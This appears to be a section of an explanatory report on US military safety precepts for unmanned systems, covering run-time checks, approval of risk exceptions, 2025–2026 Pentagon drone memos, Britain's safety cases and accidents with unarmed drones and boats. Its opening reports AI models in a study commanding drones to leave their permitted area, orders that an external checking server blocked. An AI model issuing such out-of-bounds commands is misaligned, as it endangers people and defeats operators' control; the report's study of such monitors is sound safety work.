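*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested fixed checks on the commands that AI models sent to drones. A server applied the checks before passing commands on to the drone's autopilot. In 62 of the main trials, a model ordered the drone to leave its permitted area, and the server rejected every such order. Five of these rejections happened during flights of a real aircraft. In simulation, the server also rejected every order to climb to 5,000 metres.

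These results support the basic design and show that the models did issue commands that needed stopping. But if the 62 trials were a random sample, the failure rate could still be almost 5%. The researchers had not proved that the check works for all inputs, though a proof should be feasible for such a simple program. The boundary was also only two-dimensional. Commands from another program could reach the autopilot without passing through the server, but a check inside the autopilot would cover those too.

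In the study, the AI also did not control urgent functions. After real aircraft landed, an automatic function shut off the motors between 1.3 and 5 seconds before the model commanded it. An emergency function that waited for the model could be delayed by that much.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a more demanding flight test on an F-16 fighter, in which a human pilot stood in for unpredictable software. The jet flew straight at an invisible boundary, and the safety filter banked it until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll the jet across, but the filter kept the actual roll rate small and the jet stayed inside.

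This filter adjusts commands gradually, whereas the monitor in the rollover example switches to a separate recovery function. In its simplest form, the method limits an aircraft's closing speed to a fixed multiple of its remaining distance from the boundary. If that multiple were 0.1 per second, for example, an aircraft could approach at up to 200 metres per second from 2,000 metres away and 50 metres per second from 500 metres away. At the boundary, it could not go any further. The calculation for a real jet is more complicated because the jet has to bank before it can turn. The test is good evidence that such a filter can control a fast aircraft, but the jet was crewed and the boundary was fixed and known.

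### Does a learning switch still matter?

In 2021, the Department of Defense expected most machine learning to take place before deployment for the foreseeable future. A drone trained this way does not learn during a mission, so there is no learning to switch off. Its behaviour changes when someone installs new software, which may be installed across the whole fleet at once.

The principle behind OSP-11 still applies, but the operator's switch no longer enforces it. Whoever approves the update decides whether untested behaviour reaches the field. The operator needs to know which version is running and what has changed, and should be able to return to the previous version. A switch is still useful for software that stores notes from one mission to the next, because those notes can change its behaviour without retraining.

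Switching off a whole autonomous function may also be more useful than switching off its learning. The Department calls this flexible autonomy and recommends it when people have lost confidence in a function. But it can cause new failures. In one of the Department's examples, removing a drone's remote-control function also removes the check on all its incoming messages, and a corrupted message then makes the software fail. SERC recommends treating fallbacks and the ability to disable a model as traceable parts of the design, which would make such dependencies easier to find beforehand.

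Frequent updates put the most pressure on validation. If a new version arrives every two weeks and full validation takes six, three newer versions will exist by the time engineers approve the first. Run-time assurance can shorten the work, because engineers don't have to prove an unchanged rollover monitor again whenever the navigation software changes. But they still have to retest target recognition with every update that could affect it, because no fixed limit catches a confident misidentification.

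## How binding the rules are and who approves exceptions

The safety precepts are guidance, so a programme can tailor one or depart from it. However, it is not supposed to expose people to a known hazard until an official with the right authority has accepted the risk in writing. This includes any risk that remains after engineers have tested an update.

### When guidance becomes an obligation

The Pentagon task force behind the first guide wanted "guidance vice direction", meaning guidance instead of orders, according to *Safety of Unmanned Systems*, a 2008 briefing by Demmick. In 2021 the Department of Defense asked programmes to record whether they follow each precept, give engineering reasons for any departure, and have the appropriate authority review and approve the added risk. It also expects them to write new precepts for hazards that the general ones do not cover.

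A precept binds a manufacturer once the programme office writes it into a contract. Under PSP-3, the office's safety team checks which precepts apply and turns them into requirements in the contract or specification. These requirements have to be more precise than the precepts. In a dispute, it would be hard to prove that an abort function was "appropriate and feasible", but a test can show whether a robot at full speed stops within 40 metres of receiving an abort command.

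If a programme tailors the precepts, officials should approve the tailored set at the programme's first major review and use it as the baseline for later reviews. This avoids repeating the same argument, but officials may decide on a departure from the precepts before they know how the finished machine behaves. In 2007 the Department of Defense wanted programmes to address departures at every milestone decision, when officials decide whether a programme may enter its next phase. The 2021 rule refers only to "program reviews".

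The wording of the operating rules also became softer. In 2007, three of the five rules used "shall" (OSP-2, OSP-3 and OSP-5), while all twelve current rules use "should". The change had no legal effect, because the earlier guide was not binding either. But crews and programme offices can no longer tell from the wording which rules most concern safety specialists.

The precepts initially had most influence on the largest programmes. Demmick reported that in July 2007 an under secretary of defence endorsed the guide for all unmanned systems and made the precepts a "special interest item" in reviews of ACAT ID programmes, the biggest purchases, for which the Pentagon's leadership makes the main decisions. Reviewers would ask about the precepts, but a programme did not have to satisfy them all. A handful of robots bought to meet an urgent request, like SWORDS, would not normally fall into this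 category.

### What existing policy covered in 2007

The study that compared the first 30 precepts with more than 115 policy documents produced these results, according to the Department of Defense.

| Number of precepts | Department-wide policy | Service policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete | Complete |
| 3 | Complete | Partial |
| 4 | Partial | Partial |
| 9 | None | Partial |
| 12 | None | None |
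| 1 | Not compared | Not compared |

The twelve precepts that no policy backed included some of the most important for an armed machine. Among them were OSP-2 (treat the system as unsafe until verified), OSP-4 (arm late), and precepts on valid commands, uncommanded firing, the abort function, separate arm and fire messages, and safe recovery. The twelve also included the rule that reviews should examine departures from the precepts, so no policy required anyone to check whether the others were followed.

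The count is approximate because the study's staff treated weak evidence inconsistently. They classed the rule on reviewing departures as having no policy behind it, although they found two Department-wide documents that implied it. They classed OSP-3 as partly covered because one Army manual implied it. They found no policy behind OSP-4, although the guide's notes on that rule cite two US military standards and a NATO standard that cover parts of it.

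Demmick said the next steps were to turn the guide into a military handbook in 2008 and to update policy to cover the precepts. The 2021 revision was still a guide and no longer listed the policies behind each precept.

Binding requirements have come through other documents. Fuze standards were already mandatory, and in 2012 Directive 3000.09 added a senior review of some autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense also made joint safety reviews mandatory through Instruction 5000.69. None of these documents requires mechanics to stay away from a returning robot whose state is unknown, so OSP-2 still depends largely on each service's own procedures.

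### The weapons-safety boards

The Army Weapon System Safety Review Board, the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board and the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board review the safety of their services' weapons. When two or more services or defence agencies intend to use a weapon, the boards review it jointly under the Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014). The Department of Defense credits Special Operations Command with co-sponsoring this effort.

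A joint weapon safety review uses the services' existing reviews instead of adding another, according to AcqNotes' *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Process*. Weapons bought for urgent joint needs must still be reviewed, as must later changes that could affect safety.

The boards rely mainly on a safety data package, a detailed study that the programme submits. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) calls for a description of the weapon's whole sequence from storage to target, with every safety-critical function marked. The package also includes the hazard analyses, the number of hazards at each level of risk, signed risk acceptances and any failure to meet standards such as those for fuzes. Specialist panels examine fuzes and software, and the programme must report which of their findings are unresolved.

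One purpose of the 2021 revision was to support these reviews better, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022). A board can therefore ask why a programme departed from a precept, even though the precepts are not mandatory. However, the programme writes the package, and the programme manager should agree to its contents before submission. A board that sees only the package may miss a hazard that the programme's engineers overlooked.

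### One departure from report to signature

Take an invented programme for an armed ground robot. OSP-4 calls for loading the gun as late as possible, but the unit wants to load it in the depot because soldiers loading it at the gate would be exposed to snipers. The departure could go through the process like this:

1. A safety engineer reports the hazard of a loaded gun in a building where people work. A shot could kill somebody, so the severity is Catastrophic. With only a written procedure to keep the gun safe, the engineer rates the probability as Occasional, which makes the code 1C and the risk High.
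2. The designers add a steel block that prevents firing until a soldier removes it at the gate. They also keep the firing power disconnected until then. Analysis and tests lower the probability to Remote, so the code is now 1D and the risk Serious.
3. The programme office records the departure, the reason for it and the evidence, then presents them at the first major review. If the reviewers agree, loading in the depot with the block fitted becomes part of the baseline.
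4. A representative of the units that will use the robot formally agrees to the risk. The Department of Defense requires this before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.
5. The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, signs the risk acceptance before anyone works near the loaded robot.
6. The programme includes the signed document in its safety data package. The board may accept the argument or raise findings for the programme to resolve.
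7. The engineers keep tracking the hazard. If blocks start breaking in service, they rate it again, and a more senior official may have to sign.

The level of risk determines who signs to accept it. Under the Pentagon's usual arrangement, a service's acquisition executive accepts High risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious risks, and the programme manager accepts the rest.

This gives a programme a reason to prefer low estimates. If the engineers had rated the shot Improbable at step 2, the risk would have been Medium, and the manager, who is also responsible for the schedule, could have signed without the users' formal agreement. It is therefore worth having a board check how engineers arrived at a probability, particularly when a slightly higher estimate would have sent the decision to someone more senior.

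### Who may operate and maintain the system

Under OSP-5, only authorised, qualified and trained people should operate or maintain an unmanned system, and they should use approved procedures. Each condition addresses a different problem. A mechanic may be qualified to repair a robot's engine but not authorised to unload its gun. An operator trained on last year's software may follow a procedure that the latest update has made dangerous.

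In 2007 the Department of Defense noted that the services trained operators differently, and that one service might require experience in the equivalent crewed job while another might not. The Department named no services, but the Air Force long relied on qualified pilots to fly its large drones, whereas the Army trained enlisted soldiers who had never been pilots. The study of existing policy found partial support for OSP-5 in Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps documents, but listed none from the Army or the Department as a whole.

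The guide contains no accident figures to show which approach is safer. A pilot may understand airspace and weather better, but doesn't learn in a cockpit to notice a delayed video feed. Qualifications help little if the training covers the wrong task, as it did for the Patriot officers of 2003.

In 2021 the Department of Defense advised programmes to use engineering to reduce the need for training. For example, a gun that mechanically can't fire while its loading hatch is open protects a tired mechanic better than training in closing the hatch.

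The differences between services may now grow. In the Department of Defense memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (10 July 2025), the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that Group 1 and Group 2 drones, which weigh up to about 55 pounds (25 kg), be excluded from the joint minimum training standards. The services now decide what training their operators need for each mission.

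The exclusion depends on the drone's group, regardless of whether it is armed. That flexibility is reasonable for a small camera drone, but a drone weighing a few kilograms can carry a grenade. Without a common minimum, a Marine who takes over an Army drone may also have learned different procedures for arming it or dealing with a lost link.

### The July 2025 memo on small drones

In this memo, the Department of Defense kept the weapons-safety boards but told them to respond to requests to arm small drones within 30 days. A board could respond by refusing or asking for more evidence, so the deadline does not force it to approve anything. The memo doesn't specify what happens if a board misses the deadline.

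Other checks became weaker. Hegseth told the services to exempt small drones, "with few exceptions", from airworthiness requirements, which concern whether an aircraft is fit to fly, and from material release, the process of certifying equipment before troops receive it. Colonels and Navy captains can authorise their units to operate small drones, and buy and test them, including prototypes and drones that troops build themselves. Breaking Defense reported that troops can also modify small drones in the field.

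The memo also lets generals, admirals and several agencies certify items for the Blue List, an existing list of approved drones, components and software. Any US military unit can buy and operate listed items. The checks described in the memo mainly concern legal restrictions on suppliers, foreign components and cybersecurity, so listing doesn't establish that a drone can safely carry a particular munition.

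Software could be the biggest problem. The memo calls for updates within hours of an automated cybersecurity check and an expedited command decision, and for data that engineers can use to retrain models every night. A cybersecurity check can reveal a known vulnerability, but it does not test whether the new version recognises friendly vehicles as well as the old one did. PSP-4 calls for a safety assessment of every upgrade, and DSP-13 calls for learned behaviour to be validated before it can affect safety. Engineers can retrain models nightly and comply with both if they hold each new model back until they have tested it, but then troops will not receive a new model every morning.

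The memo also changes the incentives of programme executives, the officials who usually accept Serious risks, by having them rated on speed of delivery, flexibility and responsiveness. An executive who delays a weapon to fix a hazard now more clearly risks a lower rating, while nobody can count the accidents the delay may have prevented.

### Counter-drone weapons and new oversight in 2026

Hegseth went further for weapons that defend against drones. In a memo dated 28 September 2026, he told reviewers to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026). He also made Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, responsible for a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for use in weapon safety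 reviews.

The shared store could save time without removing a check. If one service has already measured how far an interceptor's fragments fly, another should not have to repeat the test. But reviewers still need to confirm that the earlier result applies. A hazard assessment for a weapon on an empty range may be of little use for the same weapon beside a motorway, and these orders cover bases and infrastructure inside the United States.

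Under a corrected memo of 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026). Components must also now send legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The correction removed a line about a deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a "fielding review", but that doesn't establish that the review itself has ended.

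The wider chain of responsibility is changing too. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. The September memo described the task force as part of this manager's organisation, but the corrected version does not. A single manager could require the same safety features across many programmes, but would also be under pressure to deliver weapons quickly, which makes independent testing more important.

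The Pentagon's operational test office provides some of that independence, because it doesn't answer to the programmes whose weapons it evaluates. Its testers can jam a drone to see how it behaves, so a review board doesn't have to rely on the programme's prediction. The proposed two-thirds cut to the office's funding would weaken this check just as other reviews become faster.

### Is faster approval safer?

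Hegseth argues for speed because "our major risk is risk-avoidance". The Department of Defense attributed most of that year's casualties in Ukraine to drones and said US units lacked the small armed drones they would need in a modern war. Soldiers can also die because a defence arrives late, but traditional safety analysis usually counts only deaths caused by faulty weapons.

Suppose a new counter-drone gun would prevent two deaths a month, and a six-month review would find a defect that would otherwise kill four people. The review would save those four people, but twelve others would die while the unit waited for the gun. If reviewers could find the same defect in one month, only two people would die during the wait. If nobody is likely to attack the unit for a year, even a six-month delay would be unlikely to lead to any deaths. The right length of review therefore depends on the threat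 and on how quickly reviewers find serious defects.

Rapid changes in technology strengthen the case, because a slow review may approve a version that nobody makes any more. While they wait, troops may use an older, less safe drone or improvise.

Rushing a useful weapon into the field can delay its use. The Army rushed SWORDS to Iraq, then kept it behind sandbags because senior leaders distrusted it. In 2021 the Department of Defense repeated, almost word for word, its 2007 warning about prototypes that reach troops without an effective safety programme, which suggests the problem had persisted.

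Quick tests also miss rare defects. If a drone's munition goes off early once in 10,000 launches, a trial of 100 launches has a 1% chance of revealing the defect. A force that then launches 50,000 of them should expect about five such accidents. The memo's plan to buy drones in small lots would limit the damage, since 1,000 launches carry about a 10% chance of at least one accident. But this helps only if units report accidents and near misses before the next, larger purchase.

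Recording the "risk of inaction" is fair in principle, because officials who accept a risk must already record the danger of going ahead. But refusals, unlike risk acceptances, go to a task force whose job is to get counter-drone weapons into use, so a reviewer may find it easier to approve a doubtful weapon than to defend a refusal. The incident repository in the Senate committee's text could provide some balance by showing what happened after approval.

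The best way to save time is probably to review different parts at different speeds. A board could examine the munition and its arming barriers thoroughly, then approve new airframes or cameras quickly as long as they can't affect those barriers. This would suit cheap drones, whose frames and radios change often while the physics of the explosive stays the same. It would not work for target-recognition software, because a software change can send a safe munition to the wrong place.

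### Britain's approach

Britain has one safety management system for all its defence organisations. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815* (2023) contains direction that organisations must follow and guidance on how to follow it. It has twelve elements, one of which covers risk assessments and safety cases. The ministry issued a new version of the *JSP815 Defence Safety Management System Guidance Framework* (2026) in September 2026.

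A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. A British programme has to make this argument, and following a list of rules is not enough. For an armed robot, it would have to explain why people could safely approach the robot after a mission, even if no rule mentioned recovery. An American safety data package contains much of the same evidence, so the two approaches differ less in practice than one might expect from their names.

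References to legislation generally mean UK law, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Defence Safety Management System SMS Framework JSP 815*. Organisations working abroad must also consider defence policy, guidance on applying UK standards and the host country's safety expectations. For a drone unit on a foreign base, a procedure that is acceptable at home may conflict with local rules about airspace or explosives.

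However, a required safety argument can still be incomplete, and Britain's arrangements did not prevent the Watchkeeper crashes of 2014 and 2015.

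## Should unmanned systems without weapons follow the same rules?

In its 2007 guide, the Department of Defense acknowledged that the problems that prompted its operating rules arose most often when an unmanned system carried weapons, but it concluded that the rules "should be considered" for any unmanned system. Its definition of an unmanned system includes mine-clearing robots, supply vehicles, search-and-rescue drones and sensors that troops leave beside a road.

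The claim is modest, because a programme can consider a rule and then reject it. The Department gave no reasons for the claim in that passage, but the project's history partly explains it. Demmick reported that the work began in the 2005 fiscal year as guidance for ground robots, and that a Pentagon task force widened it to air, ground and sea systems in October 2005. The workshops that drafted the rules came later, so the plan to cover all three kinds of system came before the rules. In 2021 the Department of Defense offered its precepts for all unmanned systems "regardless of domain or technology", and its introduction to the operating rules omits the earlier remark about armed systems.

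The two guides give some reasons elsewhere for extending the rules to unarmed systems. Vehicles can hurt people just by moving, they can bring back contamination or explosives, and they work beside people and crewed vehicles. Three other arguments are that an unarmed platform may later carry weapons, that shared procedures prevent mistakes, and that a camera drone may supply targets for somebody else's gun. Neither guide makes these arguments, which are reconstructed from scattered remarks about reused parts, common controls and improvised combinations of systems.

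### The twelve rules without a weapon

Only OSP-4 and OSP-8 mention weapons. The table tests each rule on a system that carries none.

| Rule | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OSP-1: enough mission information | Applies unchanged | A supply vehicle's controller needs a current map and a warning about people on the route. |
| OSP-2: unsafe until verified | Applies unchanged | The vehicle may move suddenly, or carry contamination or an unexploded shell. |
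| OSP-3: known and intended state | Applies unchanged | A wrong taxi speed in a mission plan can wreck an unarmed aircraft. |
| OSP-4: load and energise late | Needs adapting | The rule already covers lasers and emitters, and its logic also suits engines. |
| OSP-5: trained and authorised people | Applies unchanged | A propeller can injure an untrained mechanic. |
| OSP-6: awareness of autonomy | Applies unchanged | The operator must be able to tell a software decision from a steering fault. |
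| OSP-7: alternative recovery points | Applies unchanged | Any aircraft can run short of fuel. |
| OSP-8: consent to fire | Has no object | There is nothing to fire. |
| OSP-9: taking control | Applies unchanged | The vehicle may be heading for people. |
| OSP-10: abort | Applies unchanged | Aborting means stopping or landing. |
| OSP-11: switching learning off | Applies unchanged, if the software learns | Untested driving behaviour is dangerous in itself. |
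| OSP-12: control during a handover | Applies unchanged | A vehicle with no controller can still crash. |

Ten of the rules apply to unarmed vehicles as written, one needs adapting and one does not apply. The table shows only which rules make sense for an unarmed vehicle, not whether following them is worthwhile. The results differ for a fixed sensor, which has no route to abort and does not need a second landing site.

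Replacing "weapons" with "hazardous energy" would make OSP-4 more useful for unarmed systems. A crew would then keep a laser, a powerful radar or an engine switched off until they needed it. The matching 2007 design rule already called for builders to isolate power from propulsion as well as from weapons.

The rules on autonomy already matter for unarmed aircraft. On 5 August 2025 the software company Shield AI flew two BQM-177A target drones, which imitate enemy missiles, at a Navy range in California. One used additional autonomous behaviours, according to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A target* (2025). People on a nearby ship would need the drone's operator to know when the software was flying it.

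### Weight, contamination and explosives

A one-tonne vehicle moving at 10 metres per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 1,000 × 10² = 50,000 joules. A 4-gram rifle bullet travelling at 900 metres per second has about 1,600 joules. Either can kill, but the vehicle isn't necessarily more dangerous in proportion to its energy, because the bullet concentrates its energy on a much smaller area.

Unarmed robots may also be the most likely to bring explosives back, because forces use them to find and move unexploded shells. The Department of Defense warned in 2007 that a robot exploring an unknown area can come back contaminated. Apart from the steps for the gun, the procedure for a robot returning after an hour without contact would still apply to an unarmed one.

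Ordinary safety rules for lorries, forklifts and cranes are not enough for unmanned systems, even unarmed ones, because they assume a driver who can see somebody in the way and brake. The first three operating rules and the rule on taking control mostly compensate for the missing driver, and a supply robot has no driver either. In 2007 the Department asked designers to make vehicles distinguish obstacles from humans, and gave the example of a wounded soldier lying nearby. An unarmed robot that mistook the soldier for a low bump could drive over and kill them.

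This is the best argument for the extension, because it explains why rules that engineers learned mostly from armed machines should work elsewhere. Having no crew aboard is more dangerous when the machine carries a weapon, which is why engineers noticed the problem. The argument does not justify extending OSP-8, or the parts of other rules that deal only with firing.

### One runaway fault, with and without a gun

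The risk matrix shows how much difference the weapon makes. It requires a probability for each mishap. An earlier edition of the standard, reproduced in an NDIA presentation, gave example ranges of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 for "Occasional" mishaps and 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million for "Remote" ones.

Suppose two one-tonne ground vehicles are identical except that one carries a machine gun, and both can suffer a fault that locks the throttle open. The probabilities in the table are invented and cover each vehicle's lifetime.

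| | Unarmed vehicle | Armed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a runaway | 1 in 50 | 1 in 50 |
| Chance that a runaway ends in a fatal collision | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |
| Chance that the same fault also fires the gun | None | 1 in 5 |
| Chance that the burst kills somebody | None | 1 in 2 |
| Chance of a death from collision | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Chance of a death from gunfire | 0 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
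| Code and risk | 1D, Serious | 1C, High |

Both vehicles have the highest severity rating, Catastrophic, because either could kill somebody. The gun makes a death five times as likely and raises the risk by one level, so a more senior official would have to accept that risk.

The two vehicles also need different safety measures. An independent emergency brake that stops 99 runaways in 100 cuts the chance of a fatal collision to 0.000005. This makes the unarmed vehicle much safer, but its risk is still rated Serious because the Remote probability band is so wide. The armed vehicle's risk stays High because the brake does not reduce the danger from the gun. If the engineers also keep the firing circuit disconnected, and this makes an accidental burst a thousand times less likely, the total chance of a fatal accident falls to 0.000007 and the armed vehicle's risk falls to Serious.

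The matrix doesn't reflect how many people an accident kills. If a collision kills one person on average and a burst kills three, 1,000 unarmed vehicles without these safeguards would cause 0.5 deaths over their lifetimes, and 1,000 armed ones would cause 6.5. That is 13 times as many deaths, but the codes differ by only one step. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows programmes to define severity by the number of deaths, with "a single death" as one possible band, which would show this difference.

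Where a vehicle works can matter more than whether it is armed. Suppose the unarmed vehicle delivers supplies in a crowded depot every day, and one runaway in four would kill somebody. Its total becomes 0.005, twice that of the armed vehicle, which patrols an empty perimeter. Relaxing the rules for all unarmed systems would therefore relax them for the more dangerous of these two vehicles.

### What unarmed drones and boats have done

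The clearest case is the accident aboard USS Chancellorsville, a US Navy cruiser, on 16 November 2013. A control team at Point Mugu, California, launched a target drone straight at the ship so the crew could practise defending against missiles. The drone did not respond when the team ordered it to turn away. It punched a three-foot hole in the hull and started a fire, and two people suffered minor burns. Repairs took about six months and $30 million, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship*.

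The drone was a 13-foot BQM-74, which carries no warhead. *Chancellorsville Drone Strike Accident* (2019), a blog post that quotes the Navy's report, gives its weight as 455 pounds (206 kg) and its top speed as 515 knots (about 950 km/h). At that speed, its kinetic energy would be about 7.2 million joules, about the same as the energy released by 1.7 kg of TNT.

The Navy report described several chances to prevent the accident. The control system had failed or malfunctioned several times that day, but the team on shore went ahead without telling the ship's crew. As the drone approached, people aboard the cruiser did not issue a "rogue drone" alert and disregarded a recommendation from the ship's weapons system to fire. At its top speed such a drone covers a kilometre in less than four seconds, so even a short hesitation matters.

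Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, blamed "false confidence in the system". Almost everyone involved had thought a hit extremely unlikely and had concentrated on targeting and data. On the Chancellorsville, people didn't act when the machine identified a real danger. The Patriot crews made almost the opposite mistake in 2003, when they relied too much on a machine that wrongly identified aircraft as threats.

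Navy Times' *Cruiser sailors awarded for heroism after drone strike* (2015) reports that a similar accident had already killed a civilian in 1983, when a target drone struck the frigate Antrim.

The second case is a near miss. On 2 August 2010, operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost their link to an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes after take-off. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it should have returned to base but flew the wrong way, and that the operator regained control only after switching to another ground station. Phelps writes in *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* that the helicopter flew about 23 miles at 2,000 feet and entered restricted airspace around Washington, with no reported conflict with crewed aircraft.

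AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* gives the Fire Scout's gross weight as 3,150 pounds (1.4 tonnes). ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) says it was "apparently unarmed" and out of control for roughly 30 minutes. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, while The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) also mentions an unfortunate action by a user. Whatever the cause, the return plan failed and the second station saved the flight, which supports letting a backup station take over in an emergency.

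Two accidents happened at sea within weeks of each other in 2025. In one of them, on 23 June, a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The Navy's preliminary investigation blamed an "inadvertent command", but officials did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

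In July an unmanned boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second unmanned boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters reporter Jeans identified the builders as Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A person with direct knowledge told Jeans that both accidents combined software failures with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. The Navy and both companies declined to comment, so this explanation comes from one anonymous source. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the collision was apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

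Civilian vessels have the same problems. On 10 August 2024, a motor yacht on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot unmanned boat that was collecting water samples for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The boat was a total loss at $186,000, and the damage to the yacht came to $100,000 (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, found that the boat was hard to detect and was not properly monitored (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*).

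The table grades the harm that actually occurred on the Pentagon's scale and lists the operating rules that bear most directly on each case.

| Accident | Severity of the actual harm | Most relevant rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chancellorsville, 2013 | Catastrophic, because of the cost | OSP-1: tell the ship about the faults. OSP-3: don't launch with a doubtful control system. OSP-10: have an abort that works separately. |
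| Fire Scout, 2010 | None | OSP-9: have another way to take control. |
| Lake Erie, 2024 | Marginal, because of the cost | OSP-1: watch the boat and the traffic around it. |
| Capsized support boat, 2025 | No injury that needed treatment; cost unpublished | OSP-2 and an adapted OSP-4: keep the engine isolated during a tow. |
| Drone-boat collision, 2025 | Cost unpublished | OSP-1: know that the boat ahead has stalled. OSP-10: stop the second boat. |

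It is less certain that following these rules would have prevented each accident. An abort command sent over the same faulty control system might also have failed to turn the target drone. The capsizing is the clearest case, because an engine with no power supply can't respond to any command.

These cases show that unarmed systems can cause serious harm, but not how often. Reporters and investigators pick out unusual accidents, and nobody has published how many hours comparable armed and unarmed systems are in use.

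### Platforms that carry weapons later

An unarmed platform may later be armed. The Predator began as a surveillance aircraft before the US Air Force fitted it with Hellfire missiles in 2001, and SWORDS was an armed version of a robot that soldiers used for bomb disposal.

The boats of 2025 also moved quickly from unarmed to armed use. BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft is named for an unarmed job, but about a year after the collision the Navy used the type in its first live-fire training exercise, as Barrett (2026) reported in *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*. In the same month, US forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike a maintenance facility for ships and submarines in Iran, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*. A control fault that capsizes a support boat could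 send an armed boat the wrong way a year later.

Software from an unarmed system can be reused in an armed one even when the hardware isn't. Scott's *USN demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A subsonic target* reports that the Navy's autonomy test on target drones was also meant to inform its plans for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, unmanned aircraft that will fly with crewed fighters.

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, published an open letter titled *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, to review customers' intended uses when possible, and to explore technical features that could reduce the risk of the robots being weaponized. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence.

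The letter is good evidence that people who understand these machines think customers could arm them, but it does little to show that customers won't. A buyer who arms a robot has made no promise not to, and a maker can't easily inspect a machine it sold years ago. A force that buys such robots for inspection work therefore can't rely on the pledge in place of its own rule about conversion.

Programmes should apply OSP-8 and install most of the arming hardware only when somebody adds a weapon, because most platforms never carry one and designing every delivery robot for a gun would waste money. Waiting works less well for features that engineers can't easily add later, such as a separate abort path or a flight computer that keeps complex software away from safety functions. Those features are often worth having even without a weapon, and a programme that expects a later conversion has an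 additional reason to include them from the start.

Converting an unarmed platform to carry weapons also requires a new safety assessment, even if the platform has a perfect record. In both guides, the Department of Defense cites the Ariane 5 rocket as a warning. Its builders reused a software module from Ariane 4 that served no purpose during flight. On the first flight in 1996, the module failed to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. The guidance system then sent diagnostic data that the flight computer acted on, and the rocket was destroyed about 40 seconds after launch. A robot's steering software may likewise have worked for years without anyone assessing how its errors would affect a gun.

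### People, crews and other people's weapons

Unmanned vehicles increasingly work beside people who did not choose to be near them. Under PSP-7, programme offices should put personnel safety first when an unmanned system operates alongside crewed ones. The Department gives the example of a group of drones flying with a crewed aircraft, where any drone that behaves unexpectedly could hit the aircraft. PSP-7 also covers the choice between losing the machine and endangering people. The machine should protect people under fire even if it is destroyed.

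Unmanned systems without weapons still need special operating rules. Factories have long protected workers from robots with fences and emergency stops, but a field robot has no fence, and people nearby may not know how it will move. PSP-7 is addressed to the programme office, but the soldier standing next to the machine also needs to know who is controlling it and how to stop it, which OSP-9, OSP-10 and OSP-12 cover.

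Shared procedures could also prevent errors when people move between machines. If the abort switch works the same way on a camera drone and an armed one, an operator who learned on the first is less likely to fumble on the second. In 2007 the Department suggested common interfaces, and in 2021 it made common controls a design rule. In *No accidents*, an official told Erwin that common standards could also save substantial costs and speed up delivery, because a system used by both the Army and the Air Force had to go through separate safety evaluations. This is evidence about sharing rules between services, but it doesn't show whether armed and unarmed machines should share them.

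Sharing procedures can also create bad habits. An operator who reports "weapon safe" a hundred times on a drone with no weapon may say it without looking on a drone that has one. The best solution is to keep the checks in the same order on both machines but leave the weapon check off the unarmed list, so that operators make it only when there is a weapon to check.

An unarmed drone may also help to kill people by supplying targets. If its camera's heading is wrong by one degree, it will misplace a target 3 km away by about 52 metres. If its report reaches the gun crew 30 seconds late, a truck moving at 10 metres per second will have travelled 300 metres. Either error could cause the crew to shell the wrong people, even if the drone itself operates safely.

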